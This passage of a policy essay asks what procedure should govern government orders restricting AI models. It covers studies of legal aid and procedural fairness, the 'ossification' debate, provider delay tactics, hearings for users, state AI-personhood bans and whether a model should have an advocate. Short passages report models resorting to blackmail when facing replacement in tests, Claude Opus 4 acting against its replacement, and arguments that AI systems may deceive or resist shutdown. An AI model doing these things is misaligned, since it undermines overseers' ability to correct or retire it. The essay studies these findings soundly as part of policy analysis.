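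Lawyers made more difference in some eviction cases. In a New York experiment that Carroll Seron and colleagues published in 2001, courts ruled against 51 per cent of tenants in the comparison group but only 22 per cent of those the programme helped. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) compared an offer of full representation with limited help in a Massachusetts district court. About two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, against about one third of the others. But Greiner and colleagues found no clear difference when they made a similar comparison in a specialised housing court nearby. The juvenile court experiment of the 1960s also had mixed results, with lawyers helping in one city but not in the other.

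All these trials measured how often clients won, which is only indirect evidence about accuracy because a good lawyer can win a case that the client deserved to lose. But they suggest that help matters most when one side is outmatched and the judge does little to make up for it. In a dispute over a powerful AI model, the outmatched side may be the authority, which has fewer engineers than the provider and did not see the model trained. Funding expert help for the authority might therefore improve accuracy more than funding it for the provider.

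### Acceptance

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing how people judge court procedures. In one experiment, students played rival companies, and one team was accused of spying. Sometimes each side had its own lawyer, and sometimes an investigator for the court presented the evidence. The students thought the trial was fairer when they had their own lawyers, even when they lost. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker concluded that people want control over how their case is presented, largely because they expect that control to lead to a fair result.

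Having a say can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with about 180 students, who were given a target for how many work schedules to complete. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control explained only part of the difference.

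The ranking supports a prior hearing over a later one. But the experiment probably exaggerates the gap, because its later hearing could not change the decision, while a real authority can still lift its order. The result also raises a concern, because if people feel better after speaking to someone who cannot change anything, an authority can win some goodwill with a sham hearing. However, the students gave their ratings soon after a single session, and a provider that went through several sham hearings would presumably realize that they changed nothing.

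In a review of this research, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reported that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on the result, while their opinion of the institution that made it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A provider that loses its best-selling model after a fair hearing will still be unhappy, but it may be more willing to tell the same regulator about the next flaw than it would be after an unfair one.

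It is doubtful that companies react as students do. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that a company mostly weighs the risk and consequences of being caught. Directors, and the engineers who decide how openly to talk to a regulator, may react as other people do, but they also answer to shareholders. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) adds that an authority can be popular without much procedure. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates without public notice and comment, yet 63 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably and 19 per cent unfavourably. The comparison with restriction orders is weak, because setting an interest rate affects everyone and involves no accusation.

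### Restraint

There are no experiments on whether procedure restrains abuse, so the evidence consists of individual cases and counts of cases. Bagley cites research finding that about one in three court challenges to American agencies succeeded on some ground. He also notes that courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration from suspending its predecessor's rules without the required procedure.

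People mostly sue when they think they can win, so a success rate of one in three does not mean that a third of agency decisions are unlawful. A court victory also does not always change much. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, William Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies, and found that this "did not significantly impede" the agencies' policy goals. Defenders of judicial review like this finding because it suggests that review does little harm. But if agencies nearly always get what they wanted in the end, review may also do little to restrain them.

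The best reply is that many restraints never show up in court records, because officials drop a weak plan when they know they will have to explain it. Bagley sees the same effect as a drawback, arguing that agencies avoid or weaken useful measures for fear of lawsuits. Both surely happen, and counting lawsuits cannot show whether the measures officials abandoned were good or bad.

Single cases can show more about motive. Anthropic's lawsuit led the Department of War to drop its claim that the company could switch off Claude, although one designation remained in place on other grounds. This is good evidence that procedure can restrain officials, but one case cannot show how often it does.

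### Bagley's case against procedure

Bagley wrote mainly for American liberals, who he thought had grown too fond of procedure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every required step takes staff time, which an agency could spend on its real work.
2. The same few managers have to approve many projects, so even a small step can hold up a large one.
3. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, find allies and wait for an election.
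4. Courts and White House reviewers can block a measure at the end, so agencies spend more effort defending themselves in advance and propose less.
5. All this favours whoever is happy with things as they are, which often means the companies an agency is supposed to regulate.

His best evidence for the last step is that Republicans in Congress proposed a bill to require an oral hearing with cross-examination for major rules, expecting the extra procedure to reduce regulation. He asks why, if adding procedures weakens agencies, removing some would not strengthen them.

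The argument has had a large following. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka have taken it up in their campaign to make government build and do more. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, thought Bagley had left a gap because he did not explain where to find the procedures that bind agencies now. She looked to the text of the Administrative Procedure Act.

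Most of Bagley's examples concern general rules that bind a whole industry, not orders against one company. A restriction order needs no public consultation or White House review of its costs and benefits. He accepts that due process may require an independent judge in individual cases, and that formal procedure may matter more to a person whose own rights are at stake. So his article is a poor argument against sending a provider two pages of reasons. It applies better to adding a dozen sensible requirements one at a time, since each may seem to take little work but together they occupy the few officials who understand AI models.

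### Do regulators grind to a halt?

Lawyers use the term "ossification" for the claim that procedure has nearly paralysed American rule-making. Many accepted the claim before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected all 2,792 rules that the Interior Department proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years before and after the mid-1970s, when courts, Congress and the White House are supposed to have tightened their control.

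| Interior Department rules | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final within about 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period, even though rules took longer to make. Only 17 rules took five years or more. The longer documents may be a benefit as well as a drawback, because the department often dismissed the public's comments in one sentence in early rules but answered them in later ones.

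This comparison covers two periods, and more than procedure changed between them. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave the department many controversial and scientifically difficult decisions, which explain much of the delay at its wildlife agency. Yackee and Yackee could not count rules that officials never proposed because they expected trouble. They also measured time only from when a proposal appeared, so they missed any extra months of preparation.

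Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, and that this alone makes the delay serious. Bagley objected that the worry had always been about rules with large economic effects, while most of Interior's rules were routine. He added that an agency might issue many weak rules because it was afraid to issue one strong rule, and that the number of rules should have risen anyway because the world had become more complicated.

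The objection about routine rules applies less to the Yackees' earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, because it examined only non-routine rules, as The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) pointed out. The study covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might speed rules up at first, though this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states and again reported that agencies issue numerous rules. However, officials may misjudge their own speed, and a survey cannot show what they would have done with fewer constraints.

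There is strong evidence that regulators have not stopped making rules, and fairly strong evidence that they have become slower. For AI, the slowdown is the bigger worry. Taking a year instead of 200 days may not matter much for a rule about campsites, but a leading AI model may have a successor by then.

### What the provider knows and what it will admit

A provider knows how it trained its model, which tests it ran and what changed last week, while the authority may have had access for only a few days. The provider's answer is therefore likely to contain facts that officials could not find by themselves, but the provider also wants to keep selling the model.

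Officials can get much of the value of a company's claims without having to trust the company, by giving most weight to claims that someone else can check. For example, the department and its cloud suppliers ran the military's copies of Claude, so they could have confirmed Anthropic's claim that it had no access to them. A claim that a flaw is "unlikely to matter in practice" is much harder to check and deserves less weight.

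Selective evidence is a greater danger than lies. If a model's safeguards pass a test only half the time, a provider that runs the test five times has a 97 per cent chance of at least one pass, and could send the authority only that result without lying. The authority should ask for every run, including those the provider stopped early. It can also warn the provider that it will assume the worst about any result missing without a good explanation. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that withholds results.

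### Delay as a strategy

The best-known American example of delay is the Food and Drug Administration's peanut butter standard. The agency proposed a minimum peanut content in 1959, and the dispute came down to whether it should be 87 or 90 per cent. The hearings produced a transcript of more than 7,000 pages, and the case ended only in 1970, when a court upheld the 90 per cent standard. Manufacturers could keep using cheaper recipes until then, so they had no reason to keep their arguments short, even if they believed them.

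How a review affects an AI provider depends on whether the order applies during the review. Suppose a model earns $1 million a day and will have a successor in 120 days. A review could take 30 days or be dragged out to 120. If the order is on hold during the review, a provider that is certain to lose gains $90 million by dragging it out. If the order is in force, a provider that deserves to win loses an extra $90 million when the authority takes 120 days. Keeping orders in force therefore removes the provider's reason to delay but leaves the authority with little reason to hurry.

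A fixed deadline can deal with part of this. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when a statute also set a deadline. But agencies often miss their deadlines. The wildlife agency in the Yackees' study had one year to decide many of its proposals under endangered species law, unless it got an extension. It finished just under 60 per cent of its proposals under that law within a year.

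A deadline works better if the authority loses something by missing it. For example, an emergency order could lapse unless officials renew it and give reasons. The provider could then try to delay until the order lapses, so the deadline should be paused whenever the provider asks for an extension or sends its documents late.

Page limits help keep providers from overwhelming officials with material, but the EU's limit on a provider's answer does not cover annexes of evidence. A large company could therefore comply and still send more test logs than a small office can read. Limiting evidence more tightly would be risky, because it could exclude the one log that clears the model. It would be safer to require the provider to list the documents that support each of its main points, and to let officials decide based on those. Small providers would probably welcome this too, since they have fewer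 people to prepare long answers.

No deadline fully solves the problem of models that disappear before the case is over. The two courts gave their final rulings on Anthropic 177 and 206 days after its designation, while the order on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, too soon for almost any court to reach a final judgment. American judges normally drop a case when nothing is left to decide, but they can continue if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for review. A provider could use that exception if it expected a similar order against its next model. The ruling would be most useful if it settled an issue that also applied to the new model, such as a shared safeguard or the authority's legal power.

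A tester that neither side controls can sometimes settle the facts much sooner. Good experimental evidence that this independence matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

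A regulator could collect fees from AI providers and assign testers in the same way. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few laboratories can test the most powerful models and many of their staff have worked for the companies that make them. Experts also still disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer, whereas pollution has an agreed unit of measurement. The testers would be most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a particular jailbreak works on the version in dispute and whether it works equally well on a competitor's model. They could answer those within days, before lawyers for both sides had finished preparing their arguments.

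## Who should be heard besides the provider: users, the public or the AI system itself?

Testers can determine whether a jailbreak works, but they can't tell an authority how withdrawing the model would affect a clinic that relies on it. The clinic's staff could, but the authority may have no duty to ask them. American law on whether such users must be heard comes largely from a case about a nursing home.

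### The residents of Town Court

In May 1977 the federal health department told Town Court, a Philadelphia home with about 180 elderly residents, that it failed seven of the 18 conditions for public funding and that payments would stop after two months. The home and six residents sued, arguing that it would have to close and that a forced move could seriously harm the residents. An appeals court held that the residents were entitled to a hearing before payments stopped, but that the home, like George Eldridge, could be made to wait until afterward for its full hearing.

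In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing at all. Justice Stevens reasoned as follows:

1. The law let residents choose among qualified homes. It gave them no right to stay in an unqualified one.
2. They kept their benefits and could spend them on care elsewhere.
3. The government acted against the home, and the harm to residents was "indirect and incidental". A man's family may suffer when he goes to prison, but they have no right to take part in his trial.
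4. Officials were enforcing the rules for the benefit of the residents as a whole, and the home had a strong financial reason to contest the decision.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the first step assumes the answer to the disputed question, since the residents wanted to argue that the home was qualified. He accepted that their interests were nearly the same as the home's, but they had some interests of their own and might have known things that inspectors did not.

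Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but found the distinction between direct and indirect harm simplistic, because officials who close a home to publicly funded residents mean to move them out. He reasoned instead that the home could make the residents' arguments, that many people were affected in the same way, and that nobody had accused the residents of anything. He would have required officials to hear them if a move carried a high risk of death. The evidence was too weak to show such a risk, since six earlier studies had found higher death rates after such moves and 12 had not.

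### Customers of a withdrawn model

Most of this reasoning also counts against giving a hearing to the customers of a withdrawn AI model. A business that builds a product on a model usually has a contract with the provider, but no statute entitles it to that particular model, and it can often buy another. A popular model may have millions of users, and no authority could hear them all.

Stevens's fourth reason is harder to apply here, because the rules protected Town Court's own residents. If an authority withdraws a model because it helps hackers, this mainly benefits the hackers' potential victims, while the model's customers bear much of the burden.

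He also left open the possibility that when the government acts against one person in order to restrain another, the second person has a right to some sort of hearing. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembles such a case, because the Commerce Department restrained foreign nationals by giving an order to Anthropic. A foreign engineer living in California could have argued that she was the order's target, not a bystander. She would still have had to show that losing access to a chatbot deprived her of liberty or property, which would be difficult.

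Users also cannot always count on the provider to argue for them. Anthropic complied with the June order that cut off its customers, and another company, Legion Legaltech, sued instead. A provider may care more about its relations with the regulator than about one product, especially if it has a newer model to sell. Companies and users can disagree about how much a product matters even when no government is involved. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many of them complained.

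Users will rarely know whether a model has a dangerous flaw, but they know how long they would need to switch to another and what would stop working in the meantime. A hospital that uses a model to sort scans might need three weeks to test a replacement. Knowing this would help officials estimate the loss from a mistaken order, and might persuade them to delay part of a justified one. Stevens thought officials would probably benefit from residents' views on whether to postpone closing a home while it tried to improve, but he added that even a critical witness has no constitutional right to testify. An authority can therefore question users without giving them a formal part in the case.

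A transition period may help users more than a hearing would. The trial judge in the Town Court case ordered officials to keep paying for care that residents received, and the Supreme Court left that order alone. An authority could similarly let existing customers keep limited access to a model for a few weeks while the provider accepts no new customers. This would be unsafe if the existing customers included attackers.

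### Complaints from other firms and comments from the public

In the EU, a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the AI Act. The company must describe the facts, name the provisions and explain why it thinks the provider broke them. The Act gives the company no similar right to complain that the Commission has restricted a model without good reason.

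Such a company would also struggle in court. Someone challenging an EU decision addressed to another party must normally show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), an importer of clementines failed this test because anyone could have gone into the clementine trade. A start-up that uses a withdrawn model would probably fail too, because anyone could have built a product on that model.

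EU competition law has a better arrangement. The Commission must hear outsiders who ask and who show a sufficient interest in the case, but it can set a deadline for their written comments. In an AI case, a trade association could describe the problems of a thousand small customers in one document. The Commission would have to read it with some caution, because some of the association's members may compete with the provider.

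Public comment is more useful for rules than for single orders. In 1915, in a case about higher tax valuations for every property in Denver, the US Supreme Court held that officials need not hear each owner when a decision affects everyone alike. Justice Blackmun cited that case in 1980 when he concluded that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government ended their home's Medicare and Medicaid funding. Public comment on one model could attract thousands of messages from people who like or dislike the company, and few of them would help officials decide whether a safeguard works. Public comment makes more sense when an authority is about to turn an emergency order into a lasting condition that other providers will also have to meet.

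The people an order protects may also want to be heard, and they may want the order issued sooner. Blackmun cited a study of nursing homes in which giving owners hearings before the government acted had left patients in seriously deficient homes for longer. An authority that hears only from a model's customers would get a similarly one-sided picture, because hospitals do not yet know which of them an attacker might target.

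### The legal position of the AI system

An AI system cannot bring or defend a case. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, who hold rights and duties of their own. Four states have nevertheless passed laws to prevent such recognition, and legislators have introduced bills to do the same in eight more.

| State | Measure | Status |
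|---|---|---|
| Idaho and North Dakota | No legal personhood for AI | Enacted 2022 and 2023 |
| Utah | Public bodies may not grant AI legal personhood or recognise it | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in state law excludes AI, software and machines | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No personhood for AI | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Missouri | AI is "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law | Proposed |
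| Ohio | No personhood or consciousness for AI, and no marriage to it | In committee, November 2026 |

The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) denies legal personhood to AI, along with bodies of water, weather, plants and animals. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of such bills, the early ones were mainly a reaction to campaigns to give rivers and other natural objects rights. More recent sponsors give religious reasons or worry about liability. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reported that Cody Maynard, who proposed Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for a car crash. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, also chairs the committee considering it. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reported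 in November that he thought none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote.

These laws change little now; they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, sued Utah over this in January 2025, arguing that legislators had taken over a decision that belongs to the courts. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the laws has an expiry date. It suggests making legislators renew them after ten years, or review them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

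Even where the law bans AI personhood, an official can read what a model writes about a proposed order or ask an expert whether the order might harm the model. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* could make this harder by declaring AI systems non-sentient for every purpose of state law. An official who took a model's possible suffering into account would then be contradicting the statute.

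### Reasons to let someone speak for a model

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a "realistic, non-negligible chance" that some AI systems will have moral status in the near future, meaning that how people treat these systems would matter for their own sake. They want AI companies to acknowledge the issue, find ways to estimate which systems have welfare and what would be good or bad for them, and prepare policies for treating those systems with appropriate concern. They add that AI safety remains a key priority.

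This advice is for companies, so giving an AI system a spokesman before a public authority would go beyond it. But if a company should consider how retirement might affect a model, an authority that orders a model's withdrawal has much the same reason to do so.

Jonathan Birch, a British philosopher and co-author of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people should take precautions wherever sentience is a realistic possibility, even without proof that a model feels anything. He proposes that panels of ordinary citizens help decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk. In a survey that The Regulatory Review cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. The Regulatory Review also says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness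 under any leading theory.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who work on law and philosophy, argue that giving advanced AI systems the right to own property and make contracts would make humans safer. If people can switch off or retrain a system whenever they like, a system with goals of its own has a reason to deceive or resist them. These rights would give it something to lose. The system would not have to be conscious for this to work, just as a company does not have to be conscious to respond to fines.

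Giving AI systems a way to object might also reduce their resistance. In 2025 the researcher Francesca Gomez tested ten models in a fictional office where they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. They resorted to blackmail in about 39 per cent of runs. The rate fell to about 1 per cent when they could report concerns through an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. A safety authority would be reluctant to guarantee a pause, though, and the benefit might be much smaller without one. The models may also have recognised the office as a test.

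### Objections to representing a model

A lawyer for an AI system would not know what to ask for, whereas Alberta Lessard's lawyer could be sure that she wanted to leave the hospital. The AI lawyer's client could be the model's weights, one running copy, or the character that users talk to. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, it is unclear whether the June order affected one client or two. No one knows whether stronger safeguards would be bad for a model, either.

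Asking the model does not solve this, because training shapes its answer. A provider could train a model to beg for its survival or to welcome its retirement. Birch describes a related difficulty, the "gaming problem", in which a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can imitate the signs people use to recognise feelings, whether or not it has any. If an advocate asked the same question in a hundred different ways, consistent answers would rule out a fluke of wording, but they might only reflect thorough training.

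Delay is a more serious objection, since it could hurt people whose moral status nobody doubts. In the worked example of a flaw that endangered hospitals, each extra day before the order added an expected loss of $700,000. Interviewing the model is also risky if officials suspect it of manipulating people, because it could manipulate the interviewer too.

The provider might also use the model's supposed interests to protect its own. It trained the model, controls access to it and earns money while it stays on sale. The Regulatory Review mentions the worry that companies will use claims about moral status to resist regulation. A regulator could test a provider's claim that deleting a model would be cruel by looking at how the provider treats models it retires for commercial reasons. The claim has little credibility if the provider deletes old models to save money.

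### What companies have promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The company also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences it has about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

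Anthropic's reasons for interviewing models before retiring them included safety as well as welfare. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had preferred to argue against its replacement by ethical means, but misbehaved when it had no other option. Anthropic thought that gentler retirements might make such behaviour less likely. It first interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

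Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog. When interviewed, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings", and Anthropic had suggested the format. The company called such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, because the context and the model's trust in the company can bias its answers.

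No law requires these company policies, no model can enforce them, and Anthropic could drop them. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy in his blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o is only loosely comparable, since OpenAI was responding to users and not to the model.

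A promise to keep weights could also conflict with safety. *On model weight preservation* argues that a company might have to destroy an extremely dangerous model in an emergency to prevent someone from stealing the weights or the model from copying itself elsewhere, and that Anthropic therefore should not have promised to preserve weights. One reply was to keep such weights offline in isolation, much as laboratories keep smallpox, which would also preserve the model for an appeal. If a court still found deletion necessary, the company's earlier promise would not excuse it from complying.

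### Rivers, dogs and an elephant

Some legal systems already appoint people to speak for things that cannot speak in court. New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori people who live along it. Two guardians act in the river's name. The government nominates one and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other, so neither side controls the office alone. The statute sets out the values the guardians must uphold, which gives them a firmer basis than guesswork for deciding what is in the river's interests.

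Connecticut's approach does not change the legal status of animals. Since 2016, judges have been able to appoint a volunteer lawyer or supervised law student as an advocate in cases about the welfare or custody of a cat or dog, such as cruelty prosecutions. Advocates formally represent "the interests of justice" rather than the animal. They can consult vets and animal control officers and make recommendations, which the judge may reject.

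The Nonhuman Rights Project applied for habeas corpus, the procedure Gerald Gault's parents had used, to have Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, moved to a sanctuary. An intermediate court feared that treating animals as legal persons would lead to a "labyrinth of questions" (Wills, 2022, *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny 2022*). In 2022 New York's highest court rejected the petition by five votes to two, holding that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings (Tauber, 2022). Colorado's Supreme Court ruled the same way about five other elephants in January 2025, by six votes to none.

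Happy the elephant lost her case without anyone having to deny that elephants can suffer. If strong evidence of feeling was not enough to get an elephant into court, the much weaker evidence about AI will not get a model there either. Legislators provided spokesmen for the river and the Connecticut dogs, and a model will probably also need a statute, or an authority's own rules, to get one.

Another model is a 2022 British law that lets a committee of experts report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects the welfare of animals. The responsible minister must answer in Parliament within three months, but the policy can go ahead. An earlier review led by Birch persuaded the government to extend the law to octopuses and crabs.

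### An objection that does not stop the order

An authority could combine these ideas for AI models. The order would take effect on its normal timetable, and the objection would follow:

1. The authority names an independent person whom the provider neither chooses nor pays.
2. That person questions the model in several ways, keeps every answer, and asks experts what the order might do to it.
3. She writes a short statement of any objection and how much weight the evidence can bear.
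4. The authority answers in writing when it decides whether to keep the order in force.

This arrangement avoids the objection about delay and reduces the danger that a provider will speak for itself in the model's name, although the provider still trained the model. It doesn't settle what is good for a model, and the advocate may often have to report that nobody knows. It would also look absurd for a small correction, such as a new filter on one kind of question, and would take up the time of officials who have more urgent work.

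The AI system's statement would be most useful when two measures protect the public equally well. Suppose an authority can either delete a model or lock one copy away offline, and its experts consider both safe. If deletion might harm the model, the authority can choose storage with little downside. It should not accept a greater risk to people because of a model's plea, since training can easily produce one.

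A hearing for the AI system could be a sham, because its objection will almost never change anything, and a record of polite objections could reassure the public without protecting anyone. But the record is also useful to officials. If researchers later find that a certain kind of retraining harms certain types of system, officials could look up which models they had ordered companies to retrain and whether an original copy still exists.
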